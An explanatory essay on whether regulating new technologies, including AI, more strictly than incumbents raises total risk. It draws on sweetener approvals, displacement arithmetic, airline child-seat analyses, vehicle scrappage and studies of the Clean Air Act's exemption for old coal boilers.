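# Does Regulating New AI More Strictly than Existing Technologies Reduce Total Risk?

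## What does it mean to regulate new technology more strictly than old?

Many health, safety and environmental laws set stricter standards for new products, plants and processes than for those already in use. A company that wants to build a power station or sell a new chemical often has to meet requirements that never applied to older ones. Since at least the early 1980s, lawyers and economists, most of them writing about the United States, have worried that strict rules on a new technology can increase risk when it is safer than the old one, because people may keep using the old one. Rules on artificial intelligence now raise the same concern.

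Two artificial sweeteners illustrate this arrangement. People have used saccharin since 1879. In March 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that a Canadian study had confirmed that saccharin causes cancer in rats, and that the agency would have to ban it from food. Saccharin was then the only non-nutritive sweetener on the American market, the public was indignant, and before the end of the year Congress barred the FDA from acting against it for eighteen months (Merrill, 1978, *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*).

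Aspartame, the newer sweetener, had a harder time. Its maker, G. D. Searle, petitioned for approval in 1973 and got it in 1974, but two parties objected on safety grounds, and the FDA suspended the approval in December 1975. It gave final approval only in July 1981. In *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), the FDA commissioner explained that Congress had put the burden of proof on the company, so the agency did not have to show that aspartame was unsafe. If the data fell into a "grey area", with neither safety nor danger convincingly shown, the company might have to do more tests before it could sell the sweetener. The FDA had taken the same position on another sweetener, cyclamate, a year earlier.

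The FDA could not approve aspartame on the grounds that it was safer than saccharin. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, built a general criticism of American regulation around this restriction. Merrill, a former FDA chief counsel, had already interpreted the statute to mean that once an additive does its technical job, the agency may not consider whether alternatives exist.

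Saccharin and aspartame are better evidence about the law than about harm. Huber, an engineer and lawyer, wrote that aspartame was delayed by ten years, but the official dates show a delay of a little over eight. More than two of those years went to an audit of whether Searle's animal studies were authentic, and the auditors concluded that they were. Saccharin also no longer looks dangerous. According to the FDA's *Aspartame and Other Sweeteners in Food*, more than thirty human studies have since shown that the rat results do not apply to people, and in 2000 federal toxicologists concluded that saccharin should come off the list of potential carcinogens. The delay therefore probably did little to reduce dieters' safety, but in other markets the old product may be much more dangerous than the new one.

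### The basic terms

*Total risk* is the expected harm from all the ways people meet a given need, old and new, over a stated period. For sweeteners, that means the combined harm from saccharin, aspartame, sugar and every other sweetener people use. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, calls much the same thing aggregate risk and argues that agencies lose sight of it because they attend to one hazard at a time.

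An *incumbent* is the product, practice or person already doing the job that a new technology could take over. *Displacement* occurs when a rule moves people from the regulated option to another one or leads them to go without. Sunstein points out that a government that bans one substance may push people to a replacement that is dangerous in a different way, and that an agency that screens drugs carefully may protect patients from bad ones while denying them the health benefits of good ones.

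*Vintage-differentiated regulation* is the standard name for rules whose strictness depends on when a unit entered service, with later units facing stricter requirements (Stavins 2005, *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*). The most common form is *grandfathering*, in which lawmakers exempt what already exists from a new rule or hold it to a weaker standard. Stavins finds such provisions in the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, building codes, workplace safety laws and car safety rules. Congress also treated older substances more leniently when it began to require advance approval of food additives in 1958. It exempted substances that experts generally recognised as safe, and for those already in food before that year, experience from common use could count as evidence of safety.

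*New-source bias* is the advantage that old units gain when only new ones bear the cost of a rule. Stavins traces early estimates of it to economist Robert Crandall's 1983 study of eight industrial sectors. Whether the bias raises total risk depends on how many people use the old technology because of the rule, and on how much more dangerous it is than the new one.

### Screening and standard-setting

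Age limits written into a statute are part of the difference, but Huber's main point is that old and new risks go through different procedures. Under *standard-setting*, which he associates with old risks, people may operate freely until an agency demands a change, and the agency must show that a risk justifies it. Under *screening*, which he associates with new risks, nobody may start without permission, and the applicant must show that the product is acceptable. He observes that Americans set standards for cars and for burning coal, but screen aircraft and new nuclear plants.

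The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether something is safe. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was moving towards a policy under which employers would have to prove that workplace exposure to animal carcinogens was safe, and its limit on benzene reflected that thinking. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected this approach and required OSHA to show that its standard would reduce a "significant risk". A screening agency, by contrast, can refuse a food additive or a reactor because it does not know enough. Huber thinks there is often a wide gap between acceptably safe, which a product must be for a screening agency to admit it, and unacceptably hazardous, which it must be for a standard-setting agency to exclude it.

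Merrill's account of food law shows how wide the gap in strictness can be. The FDA estimated that drinking a can of saccharin-sweetened drink a day raised the risk of bladder cancer by between zero and 4 in 10,000. It estimated that average consumption of foods containing permitted levels of aflatoxin, a mould poison that turns up in peanuts, caused between 24 and 110 cancers in 10,000. The agency moved to ban saccharin but tolerated the aflatoxin. Merrill allows that the statute may not fully explain the difference, since leaving out an ingredient is far easier than keeping mould off a crop.

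Screening also makes the applicant pay for safety information. Huber imagines a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests before an agency will license it. If the maker expects to earn only $19 million from the pesticide, it won't apply, however safe the product is. He adds that this fixed cost favours big products. One approval for a 1,000-megawatt plant costs less than two approvals for 500-megawatt plants, so companies build larger plants. For the same reason, they develop pesticides that kill more kinds of insect. By contrast, standard-setting agencies pay for their own evidence and tend to regulate the largest sources of risk, where they can do the most good, so they often leave small, unusual hazards unregulated.

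Regulatory delay hurts a company applying for a licence, which earns nothing on its research while its patents run down. But a company waiting for an agency to set a standard saves money, because it doesn't have to pay for compliance until the agency finishes, and it can pay lawyers to prolong the process.

Huber's last and, to him, most important contrast is whether the agency must consider the cost to industry. OSHA's standards had to be "feasible", which the Supreme Court interpreted in a 1981 case about cotton dust to mean that the capital cost must not threaten the industry as a whole. The Court upheld a standard under which OSHA estimated that 15 percent of textile workers would still suffer from byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter standard would have cost too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no duty to weigh economic effects when it withheld a reactor licence, and Huber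 doubted that it was even allowed to.

This distinction has exceptions. Huber concedes that the Clean Air Act mixes the two procedures, and many new technologies face no gatekeeper at all. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues nearly the opposite of Huber: agencies need so much evidence to make a rule that they delay regulating new industries, such as fracking and e-cigarettes, until those industries are politically entrenched.

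### Why lawmakers treat old and new differently

The most respectable reason for regulating new plants more strictly is that building pollution controls into a plant is often cheaper than retrofitting them. Stavins accepts this but calls it a short-term view, because the cost of a new plant gives owners a reason to keep old ones running. Another common defence is fairness. People who built or bought something under one set of rules feel cheated if the government changes the rules midway. Stavins points out that a firm may also feel cheated if it has to meet the stricter standard and its established competitor does not.

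Companies may also support regulation out of self-interest. Stavins shows why with a simple model of an industry made up of identical firms. If the government caps each firm's pollution, and firms can comply only by producing less, total output falls and the price rises. If the cap is not too severe, the price ends up above every firm's average cost, and the firms earn extra profits. Normally those profits would attract new firms, whose output would bring the price back down, but a costlier standard for newcomers keeps them out. Established companies therefore have a reason to support strict rules on new plants, especially if they have no plans to expand, since the rules also hold back rivals that do. Environmental groups often want strict rules for new sources as well, because such rules represent progress, at least symbolically.

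Legislators hear mainly from existing owners. In the 1960s, California car owners successfully fought a requirement to retrofit their cars with emission controls. Future car buyers had no comparable group to speak for them. An unbuilt factory has no workforce and no town that depends on it, so politicians risk little by imposing the cost of clean air on it.

Huber builds his own explanation on that asymmetry, after setting several others aside. He doubts that ignorance about new hazards explains the division, since experts were still unsure about asbestos and wood fires. He also doubts that only new technologies cause rare catastrophes. He argues that Congress thinks people lose little when it excludes a new risk and a lot when it removes an old one. Cleaning up an old hazard takes money and disturbs habits, and everyone affected knows it. Keeping out a new product only deprives people of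 a benefit they would have had. Huber writes that consumers do not know about this loss, and that companies expecting a strict gatekeeper stay out of the field. The saccharin episode fits this explanation well. Saccharin's users knew exactly what they were about to lose, and Congress stepped in within months, whereas aspartame had no comparable public waiting for it.

### Huber's claim about substitutes

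Stricter regulation of new products could still reduce total risk if those products mostly brought new dangers, but Huber denies that they do. He argues that most new products replace something else, and that regulators wrongly assume each one adds to total risk. Whether a ban makes society safer therefore "depends entirely on what is left behind." He also claims that new technologies are almost always safer than the ones they replace.

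Huber gives the example of the FDA's ban on drinks bottles made of acrylonitrile, a carcinogenic plastic, because traces of it leached into the drink. By his account, exploding glass bottles had caused tens of thousands of injuries a year in the United States before plastic ones arrived, yet the FDA had no legal power to compare the two. He also cites electricity, where one agency regulated nuclear plants and another regulated the pollution from coal, and neither had any encouragement to ask which was safer. *Redistributing Risk* (1985), an article in the same magazine, *Regulation*, argued that a new coal or nuclear plant usually meets tighter standards and stands farther from people than the older plant whose output it displaces.

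Huber proposes reorganising the agencies around "risk markets", or groups of products that do the same job. A single Electric Power Safety Administration would oversee every way of generating electricity, and one set of criteria would cover old and new food ingredients. Regulators would then judge new products against existing ones. They could be as cautious as they liked about disturbing old products, so long as they let in new ones that did better, and they would find it easier to compare two sweeteners than to establish that either was absolutely safe. Critics objected that different kinds of risk cannot be measured or compared. Huber answered that an agency that refuses to compare them will in practice accept old risks and exclude new ones. Sunstein agrees with much of Huber's analysis but prefers a less drastic change. He would leave the agencies as they are, let them weigh the risks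 of substitutes unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and have the White House office that reviews regulations coordinate them.

Huber argues from examples and does not count how often new products replace old ones or how often the replacements are safer, though both figures matter to his conclusion. In a later essay, *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, he made the more modest claim that new technologies are safer "on average". Some may still be less safe, and a screening agency exists to catch those.

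### The two comparisons for AI

The alternative to an AI system may be a person or an older method. A strict rule on driverless cars leaves more of the driving to humans, and a strict rule on diagnostic software leaves patients with ordinary care or, in some places, no care. This can happen without a grandfather clause, because human drivers, doctors and recruiters already work under their own licences, professional rules and liability, and a law that applies only to machines does not change those.

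Equal treatment is also harder to define for AI than for two sweeteners. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* recommends holding organisations to the same existing law whether a human or a machine caused the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. It concedes that most human activities have no agreed measure of performance, though some do, such as reading medical scans. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate it would accept from high-risk AI, and current AI standards deal almost entirely with how companies build and manage their systems. Without an accepted failure rate, it is difficult to tell whether a regulator is holding AI to a stricter standard than people.

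The incumbent may also be an earlier AI model, and this case looks more like that of the power stations. Suppose a government places new duties on each new *frontier model*, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, but exempts those already in use. If the duties delay the new model or raise its price, some users will stay with an older one. Whether that raises total risk depends on which model is more dangerous. Huber's presumption in favour of the newcomer is weakest here, because a new model may refuse harmful requests more reliably than its predecessor but do greater damage when it fails, since it is more capable.

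## When can a strict rule on the new raise total risk?

A strict rule can make a new technology safer for the people who still use it while driving others away. Total risk rises if the extra harm to those who leave exceeds the harm the rule prevents among those who stay.

### The accounting

Suppose *s* units use the new option and each causes an expected harm of *a*. A unit might be a car, a power plant or a patient, and harm might mean deaths, injuries or tonnes of pollution. A rule cuts the expected harm from each unit by *g*. It also makes the new option more expensive, slower to arrive or less useful, so *d* units switch to an alternative with an expected harm of *b* each.

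Each unit that leaves now causes *b* instead of *a*, and each of the *s* − *d* units that stay causes *g* less than before. Therefore:

change in total harm = *d*(*b* − *a*) − (*s* − *d*)*g*

Suppose a market has 100 users, 40 of the new option and 60 of the old one. The new option causes a harm of 2 per user and the old one a harm of 5, so total harm starts at 380. The rule cuts the new option's harm to 1.5 per user. The effect on total harm depends on how the new option's 40 users respond.

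| Case | Harm from the new option | Harm from everything else | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | 300 | 380 |
| Rule, and nobody leaves | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Rule, and ten return to the old option | 45 | 350 | 395 |
| Rule, and ten turn to something with harm 1 | 45 | 310 | 355 |

The rule makes the new option a quarter safer, which reduces total harm by 20 if no units switch back to the old option. If ten do, the rule increases total harm by 15.

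An agency that keeps records only on the new option would see a fall from 80 to 45 and might consider the rule a great success. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI governance, argues that rules on AI tend to produce this pattern, in which harm appears to fall in the regulated area while it grows elsewhere, often among people who are harder to observe. The paper offers no measurements, and harm can shift elsewhere without the total rising. If only four of the 40 units went back to the old option, the total would still fall, to 374.

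Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point, *d* = *sg*/(*b* − *a* + *g*). In the example, that is 20/3.5, or about 5.7 units, 14 percent of the new option's users. The break-even point varies considerably with the inputs. If the old option's harm were 2.5 instead of 5, half the users could leave before total harm rose. But if the rule cut the new option's harm by only 0.1, it would backfire once about 3 percent of them left. The rules most likely to backfire are therefore those that slightly improve something already much safer than the alternative.

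Displacement can also reduce total harm. In the table's last case, the ten displaced units move to something safer than the new option, so total harm is lower than if everyone had stayed. Huber's presumption that people fall back on something worse may therefore be wrong in a particular market. Some people will use no substitute, and for them *b* is the harm of going without. That harm may be close to zero for someone who gives up diet drinks, but far greater than *a* for a patient who goes untreated.

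Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, simulated how owners of American power stations decide when to replace a boiler and what to replace it with, using a model fitted to data from 1985 to 1995. When he made the federal rule on new boilers 10 percent stricter, owners replaced fewer old boilers, as critics of such rules would expect. But after ten years sulphur dioxide emissions were 10 percent lower than in his baseline, because nearly all the boilers that owners no longer built were coal-fired, and investment in cleaner oil and gas boilers hardly changed. Making the rule 10 percent weaker led to about 50 more new coal boilers and raised emissions by 4 percent.

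### Child seats on aircraft

This kind of accounting also applies when neither technology is new, as with flying and driving. American aviation regulators have used it to decide whether small children need their own seats on planes. Children under two may fly on a parent's lap. A rule requiring child seats would protect them in some crashes, but parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead.

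*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimated that requiring child seats on planes would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. It then calculated what share of families would have to switch to driving for road deaths to cancel that benefit. The main estimate was 5.4 percent, assuming that each flight not taken meant 300 more miles of driving and that parents with small children had about a third of the average driver's risk of a fatal crash. If the drive was 200 miles, the threshold rose to about 13 percent. If parents had the same risk as the average driver, it fell to about 1 percent. For flights that replaced fewer than 135 miles of driving, driving was safer, so switching would have reduced deaths.

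A regulator can't predict from the break-even point alone how many families would drive. In its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the rule would raise the cost of a trip by 45 percent for an average family with a baby. It assumed that a third of families would drive on trips of under 500 miles, and that 5 percent would drive on trips of 1,000 to 1,500 miles. Overall, about 14 percent of families would switch to driving. The FAA calculated that this would cause 72 more deaths over ten years, compared with perhaps one life saved on a plane.

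People disagreed about how many families would switch, which nobody had measured. The National Transportation Safety Board had rejected an earlier FAA analysis because it thought the estimates of switching were too high. The American Academy of Pediatrics had said that no data supported the concern. The FAA admitted that the response to price was "not well established", but even if only a fifth as many families switched as it estimated, there would still be about 14 extra deaths for each one prevented.

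By the FAA's figures, the rule would do net harm if as few as 0.2 percent of families switched to driving. Newman and his colleagues had found a much higher threshold eight years earlier. The FAA's threshold was lower partly because flying had become so much safer that the seats could prevent very few deaths.

### Why owners keep old machines longer

Parents can decide to drive as soon as a ticket becomes too expensive. With machines, displacement is often slower and harder to see, because the owner keeps the old machine longer. Stavins explains this with a standard model of when companies replace equipment.

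A company buys a machine at price *M*. The machine earns a net revenue of *NR* a year, before maintenance. Maintenance costs *C*(*t*), which rises as the machine ages. If the company keeps the machine for *T* years and the interest rate is *r*, the purchase is worthwhile only if

∫₀ᵀ [*NR* − *C*(*t*)] e^(−*rt*) d*t* ≥ *M*

A machine's revenue over its life, minus maintenance and discounted for time, must at least cover its price. In a competitive industry, companies keep adding machines until the last one just pays for itself. They run each machine until maintaining it costs as much as it earns.

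A simple example that ignores interest shows what happens when a rule applies only to new machines. Suppose a machine costs $50,000 and earns $10,000 a year, while its maintenance cost starts at zero and rises steadily by $1,000 a year. The owner should scrap it after ten years, when maintenance reaches $10,000 a year. By then it has earned $100,000 and cost $50,000 to maintain, leaving $50,000, which just covers the purchase price.

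Now suppose the rule adds $22,000 to the price of a new machine, bringing it to $72,000. Nobody would buy one at the old revenue. As machines wear out and companies don't replace them, the product becomes scarcer and its price rises, until a machine earns $12,000 a year, enough to cover the new cost. It is then worth keeping a machine until its yearly maintenance also reaches $12,000, which takes twelve years instead of ten. Machines bought before the rule earn the higher revenue too, so their owners also wait two more years to replace them. Stavins adds that owners have a reason to spend more on maintenance throughout a machine's life, which delays replacement further.

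If an old car breaks down and would be worth only $1,800 after a $2,000 repair, the owner scraps it. If a rule makes new cars more expensive, more people want used ones, and the same car might sell for $2,300 once repaired, so the owner repairs it. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who analysed it in the early 1980s. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2022) gave what they believe is the first formal proof of the effect. In their model, anything that raises the price of new cars, whether an exhaust standard or a tax, lowers the rate at which people scrap old ones.

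Owners can also use old equipment more heavily. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) note that when new coal plants must install costly pollution controls, power companies may run their exempt plants harder as well as longer. Counting the old machines still in service would not reveal this heavier use. The delay in retirement, at least, has empirical support. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) found in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* that the Clean Air Act's stricter treatment of new boilers made exempt ones less likely to retire.

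### What makes the effect large

The effect is larger when equipment lasts a long time. A company that must replace its machines every three years cannot put off complying with a new rule for long. But power plants and buildings can stay in use for decades, and Stavins expects the worst results for these.

The risk added by delaying replacement also depends on how much safer each new generation is. If new machines are much cleaner than old ones, every year of delay adds a lot of pollution, but if they are no cleaner, delay costs money without adding pollution.

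Old units may also get worse with age, so a rule that delays their replacement keeps the worst ones in use. Jacobsen and his co-authors compared emissions from the same cars at different ages. At 25 years old, a car emitted 170 percent more nitrogen oxides and 750 percent more hydrocarbons per mile than it had at four, because its pollution controls had broken down. Its carbon dioxide emissions per mile did not change, since cars have no carbon dioxide controls that could fail. Keeping old cars in use longer can therefore do much more damage to city air than to the climate.

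A strict rule on a new technology can also raise total risk only if users can switch to an existing one. A used car is a close substitute for a new one, so a modest rise in new-car prices can shift many buyers to used cars. How many old cars then stay on the road depends on how strongly higher used-car prices lead owners to repair cars instead of scrapping them. Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, call this responsiveness the scrap elasticity. In their simulations of stricter fuel-economy standards, as reported by the World Economic Forum (2015), older cars staying in use offset 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings, which weakens the rule but leaves most of its benefit.

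Stavins suspects that competition also makes power companies more likely to keep old plants running, because they have to save money where they can. A monopoly whose regulator lets it pass costs on to customers has little reason to do so. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Finally, the effect of tightening a rule depends heavily on how many units are exempt at the time. In Heutel's simulation, owners of exempt boilers kept them when the rule became stricter, since a replacement would not be exempt. Owners of boilers already under the rule replaced them sooner, because newer boilers polluted less and so cost less under the rule. Replacement fell overall largely because 87 percent of boilers were exempt at the start. As exempt units disappear, the same rule could begin to speed up replacement.

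### No rule, or the same rule for everyone?

The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) reported "fundamental disagreement" about whether stricter controls on new plants reduce emissions or, at least for a time, increase them. It also noted that assessing a rule change involves estimating both what will happen with the change and what would have happened without it. People who call a strict rule on new plants counterproductive may mean that it is worse than no rule, or only that it is worse than a rule that covers old and new plants alike.

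Suppose that in the earlier example four units go back to the old option. Total harm falls from 380 to 374, so the rule is better than nothing. Now suppose the government also applies the rule to old units, which cuts their harm by 0.5 each, and nobody switches because both options become less attractive by the same amount. Total harm falls to 330, a reduction of 50, compared with 6 when the rule covers only new units.

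Stavins concludes that rules aimed at new pollution sources delay the replacement of old ones and make environmental protection more expensive than equivalent rules for everyone would. He thinks such rules may leave the environment worse off than no regulation, but only "in some limited cases."

A rule on new plants can keep some old plants open and still reduce total harm. In the example, repealing the rule would raise total harm by 6, while extending it to the old units would reduce total harm by 44. Evidence of new-source bias is often treated as an argument for deregulation, but it may instead be a reason to regulate old sources more strictly.

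Jacobsen and his co-authors simulated the American car market over twenty years, with people free to buy, repair or scrap cars as prices changed. Introducing a set of stricter exhaust standards for new cars a year earlier would have brought a net benefit of $25 billion to $30 billion, even though the higher prices kept some dirty old cars on the road. Charging every car, old or new, an annual registration fee equal to the damage its pollution caused did much better, with a net benefit of $333 billion and a one-third fall in emissions. Charging only new cars, with a single fee for their lifetime damage, made society $20 billion worse off. Buyers chose cleaner models, but they also bought fewer new cars and kept old ones longer.

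In 28 US states, existing fees depend on a car's age or value. The owner of an 18-year-old car there pays about $100 a year less than the owner of a four-year-old one, although the older car does about $700 more damage.

An equal rule would force owners of old plants to pay for retrofits or close them. In the car simulation, the annual fee on cars over 20 years old exceeded $2,000, more than such cars were worth, and poorer households are more likely to own them. The benefit of an equal rule can also be hard to predict. Heutel found that ending the exemption for old boilers in 1985 would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 60 percent within ten years. But when he changed his model so that the rule penalised a boiler's total emissions instead of its emissions per unit of fuel, the cut was only about 5 percent, because owners could run old boilers less instead of replacing them. He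 considers this version less realistic because the actual standards limited emissions per unit of fuel.

Regulators can treat old and new plants alike without requiring the same equipment in each. Stavins prefers a cap on total pollution, with permits that companies can trade. The owner of an old plant then needs a permit for each tonne it emits and could sell the permits if the plant closed, so the plant's age no longer gives it an advantage. Each owner can choose whether to retrofit the plant, replace it or pay for permits.

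### Short-run harm and long-run gain

A rule that raises total risk at first may lower it later, because old equipment eventually wears out. In the original example, suppose ten units go back to the old option and total harm is 15 higher each year while the old units last. Once those have worn out, all 100 units use the new option, and each causes a harm of 1.5 a year instead of the 2 it would cause without the rule. The rule then reduces total harm by 50 a year.

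If the old units last six years, the rule adds 90 units of harm and then offsets them in less than two years. If they last thirty years, it adds 450, and offsetting those takes another nine years. In the second case, the rule has increased total harm after twenty years but reduced it after fifty, so any claim about total risk needs to state the period it covers. Even a rule that reduces total harm may harm people in its early years who get nothing from the later improvement.

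Stavins reports that Gruenspecht's estimates for the stricter American car standards of 1981 followed this pattern, with carbon monoxide emissions about 1 percent higher over the first four years but 4.5 percent lower by 1990. Cars wear out fairly quickly, but Stavins considers the "short term" very long for power plants.

The long-run gain may be larger than these sums if a strict rule leads engineers to invent better controls. Heutel left such invention out of his model and warned that the model probably overstates emissions under stricter rules, especially in later years. But each time a government tightens the rule for a new generation of equipment, it gives owners another reason to delay replacing their old equipment.

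The long-run gain also depends on the old option eventually disappearing. A practice such as people driving themselves does not wear out the way boilers and cars do. If a strict rule keeps a safer replacement too expensive or off the market, the early harm could continue for as long as the rule does.

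## Did strict rules for new power plants and cars keep dirtier ones in use?

In 1977, the US Congress exempted existing power stations from strict new pollution controls, expecting most of them to close before long. Lawmakers assumed that a coal-fired boiler lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to the 2022 draft of the boiler study by Bialek-Gregory and colleagues.

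The exemption may have kept these boilers open, but coal plants may also last longer than anyone expected. For four decades, economists have tried to separate the effect of strict rules on new equipment from the other factors that determine when owners replace power plants, factories and cars. Most found that the rules kept some old equipment in use, but far fewer found that they made the air dirtier than it would have been without them.

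### How New Source Review works

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to a federal limit on sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Large new boilers could emit no more than 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat they produced. Owners could meet this limit by burning low-sulphur coal.

In 1977 Congress added *New Source Review*, a programme that requires a company to get a permit before building a large new source of pollution. According to Bialek-Gregory and colleagues, a large new power-station boiler had to meet the earlier limit and also remove up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide that its coal would otherwise release. Burning cleaner coal was no longer enough to comply, so in practice the owner had to install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas.

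In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. A boiler with a scrubber also burns about 2 percent more fuel to produce the same electricity. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. In areas that failed national air-quality standards, companies seeking a permit generally also had to secure matching pollution cuts elsewhere.

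Power-station boilers were exempt from these requirements if their construction began before 18 September 1978, but they still faced other rules. States set their own sulphur limits, some strict, and in 1995 the federal government opened a market in sulphur dioxide permits that covered both old and new plants.

An existing plant loses its exemption from New Source Review if its owner makes a major change that increases emissions. Such a change is a *modification trigger*. Routine maintenance and repair do not count, but Stavins describes the line between maintenance and modification as murky and subject to changing interpretation.

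The trigger can discourage improvements that would reduce pollution. Suppose an upgrade lets an old plant produce more electricity from each ton of coal. The plant becomes cheaper to run, so its owner expects to run it for more hours, and its projected emissions rise. Stavins points out that the upgrade can end the plant's exemption even if total emissions in the region fall because other plants run less. An owner who wants to keep the exemption may therefore leave the plant inefficient, or even put off maintenance and risk breakdowns.

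For about two decades, however, the government hardly enforced the trigger. In a court case against Duke Energy, a company representative admitted that by the late 1980s some of its exempt plants were often or always out of service. A company would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, spending several times what the entire generating unit had originally cost.

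In 1999 the government began accusing power companies of passing off major life-extension projects as routine work. By 2015, investigations of 275 boilers had ended in settlements and the loss of exemptions. The threat of enforcement may also have reduced pollution. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Keohane and co-authors in which power plants cut their emissions when the EPA became likely to pursue them.

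### What the exemption did to coal boilers

The most direct evidence on whether the exemption kept old boilers running comes from a 2025 article by Bialek-Gregory and colleagues. They combined federal surveys of power plants with hourly readings from smokestack monitors, which began in 1995. The article's 2022 draft covered 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017, a period in which owners retired 542 of them.

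The federal government had no reliable list of exempt boilers, so the researchers worked out which ones qualified. For large power-station boilers that started up between 1981 and 1988, they searched for the date construction began, sometimes by calling the plant. They also compiled state sulphur limits going back to the 1970s, because a boiler exempt from the federal rule might have faced a strict state one.

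They then compared exempt boilers with boilers under New Source Review. In the draft's data, exempt boilers ran for fewer hours and were more likely to have retired, but they were also older and smaller, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers therefore adjusted for age, size, state rules, permit prices, growth in electricity demand and the relative prices of coal and gas. They also adjusted for the sulphur content of each boiler's coal, which they predicted from the coal available nearby because an owner's choice of coal may depend on how long the boiler is likely to last.

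Owners might give up the exemption only for boilers worth upgrading, which would leave the weaker boilers in the exempt group. The draft therefore classified every boiler by its original status, even if it later came under the rule. As a result, its estimates average over boilers that kept the exemption and those that lost it.

After these adjustments, the published article reports that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. If these estimates are right, 1.6 percent of exempt boilers retired each year, compared with the 4 percent that would have retired without the exemption. If those rates held for twenty years, 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44 without the exemption.

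The exemption also led owners to run each boiler for about 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48 days. Power companies generally use their cheapest plants first, and a boiler without a scrubber costs less to run. Stavins describes an earlier study, Stanton (1993), which also found that companies used their newer, scrubbed plants less than their exempt ones.

One serious weakness of the comparison is that almost all the exempt boilers are older than the boilers under the rule, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. They argue in the draft that any error probably makes their estimate too low, because newer boilers are more efficient and should last longer even without an exemption. Among boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, which were closer in age, the effects were smaller but still consistent with the main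 results.

Another pattern in the draft supports the same conclusion. Among boilers built up to 1982, newer ones were more likely to survive until 2014, as one would expect. But boilers built between 1983 and 1992, most of which came under New Source Review, were slightly less likely to survive than those built in the decade before.

The researchers put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. This figure covers more than displacement. In the draft, they divided the extra emissions into three parts:

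extra emissions = *N* × Δ*h* × (*e*₁ − *e*₂) + Δ*N* × *h* × (*e*₁ − *e*₂) + *N* × *h* × Δ*e*

*N* is the number of exempt boilers, *h* is the hours each one runs in a year, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the hourly emissions of an exempt boiler and a regulated one. The symbol Δ marks a change that the exemption causes. The first part comes from running exempt boilers for more hours, the second from keeping more of them open, and the third from exempt boilers emitting more per hour than they would under the rule.

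Only the first two parts are displacement. The third comes from pollution that the rule left uncontrolled, and would exist even if every owner ran and retired boilers as before. Displacement must therefore account for less than the total damage from the exemption.

The draft's calculation compares the actual situation with one in which every boiler came under New Source Review from the start. Exempting older boilers made the air dirtier than covering all of them would have. The comparison doesn't show whether New Source Review did more harm than having no such rule. The calculation assumes that coal plants would have produced the same amount of electricity if the rule had covered every boiler. If the cost of scrubbers had led companies to use less coal, such a rule would have cut pollution by more than the calculation shows.

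The draft also found that the exemption had weaker effects where other rules were strict, as in states with tight sulphur limits and counties that failed national air-quality standards. Until about 2010 the exemption added roughly 1,000 hours of operation a year, but after that the researchers found no clear effect on hours. By then natural gas had become cheaper and the government had announced new environmental rules.

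### From $65 billion to $2.5 billion

The 2022 draft put the damage at $65 billion for 1998 alone, 26 times the highest yearly figure in the published article. The estimates of displacement were higher in the published article than in the draft.

| Effect of the exemption | 2022 draft | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of retirement | 1.5 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
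| Extra hours of operation a year | 787 | about 1,150 |
| Highest damage in a year | $65 billion | $2.5 billion |

Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimated that the exemption added about 1.5 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1998, roughly a third of what the exempt boilers emitted. To get the draft's figure, they multiplied the extra tons in each county by an estimate of the harm that one more ton would have done there in 2011. Across the country, the harm averages about $43,000 a ton.

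They warned that this method tends to overstate the damage. An estimate of the harm from one additional ton may not apply to a change of more than a million tons, and they had no estimates suited to both the place and the year. By the draft's method, the damage had fallen to just over $10 billion by 2017, when the exemption was adding about 0.5 million tons.

The published figure is lower even though the estimated effects on retirement and operating hours both grew, so the researchers must have counted fewer extra tons, put a lower value on each ton, or both. A total of $2.5 billion would imply a value of less than $1,700 a ton if they kept the draft's 1.5 million tons, or fewer than 60,000 extra tons if they kept its value of $43,000 a ton.

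The change seems to have come late, since the researchers' web page for the paper still gave $65 billion while they were revising it for the journal. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) released files with the final version that list its figures, and the draft's chart of yearly tonnage and damage is not among them. It is unclear how much of the change came from the tonnage and how much from the value of a ton.

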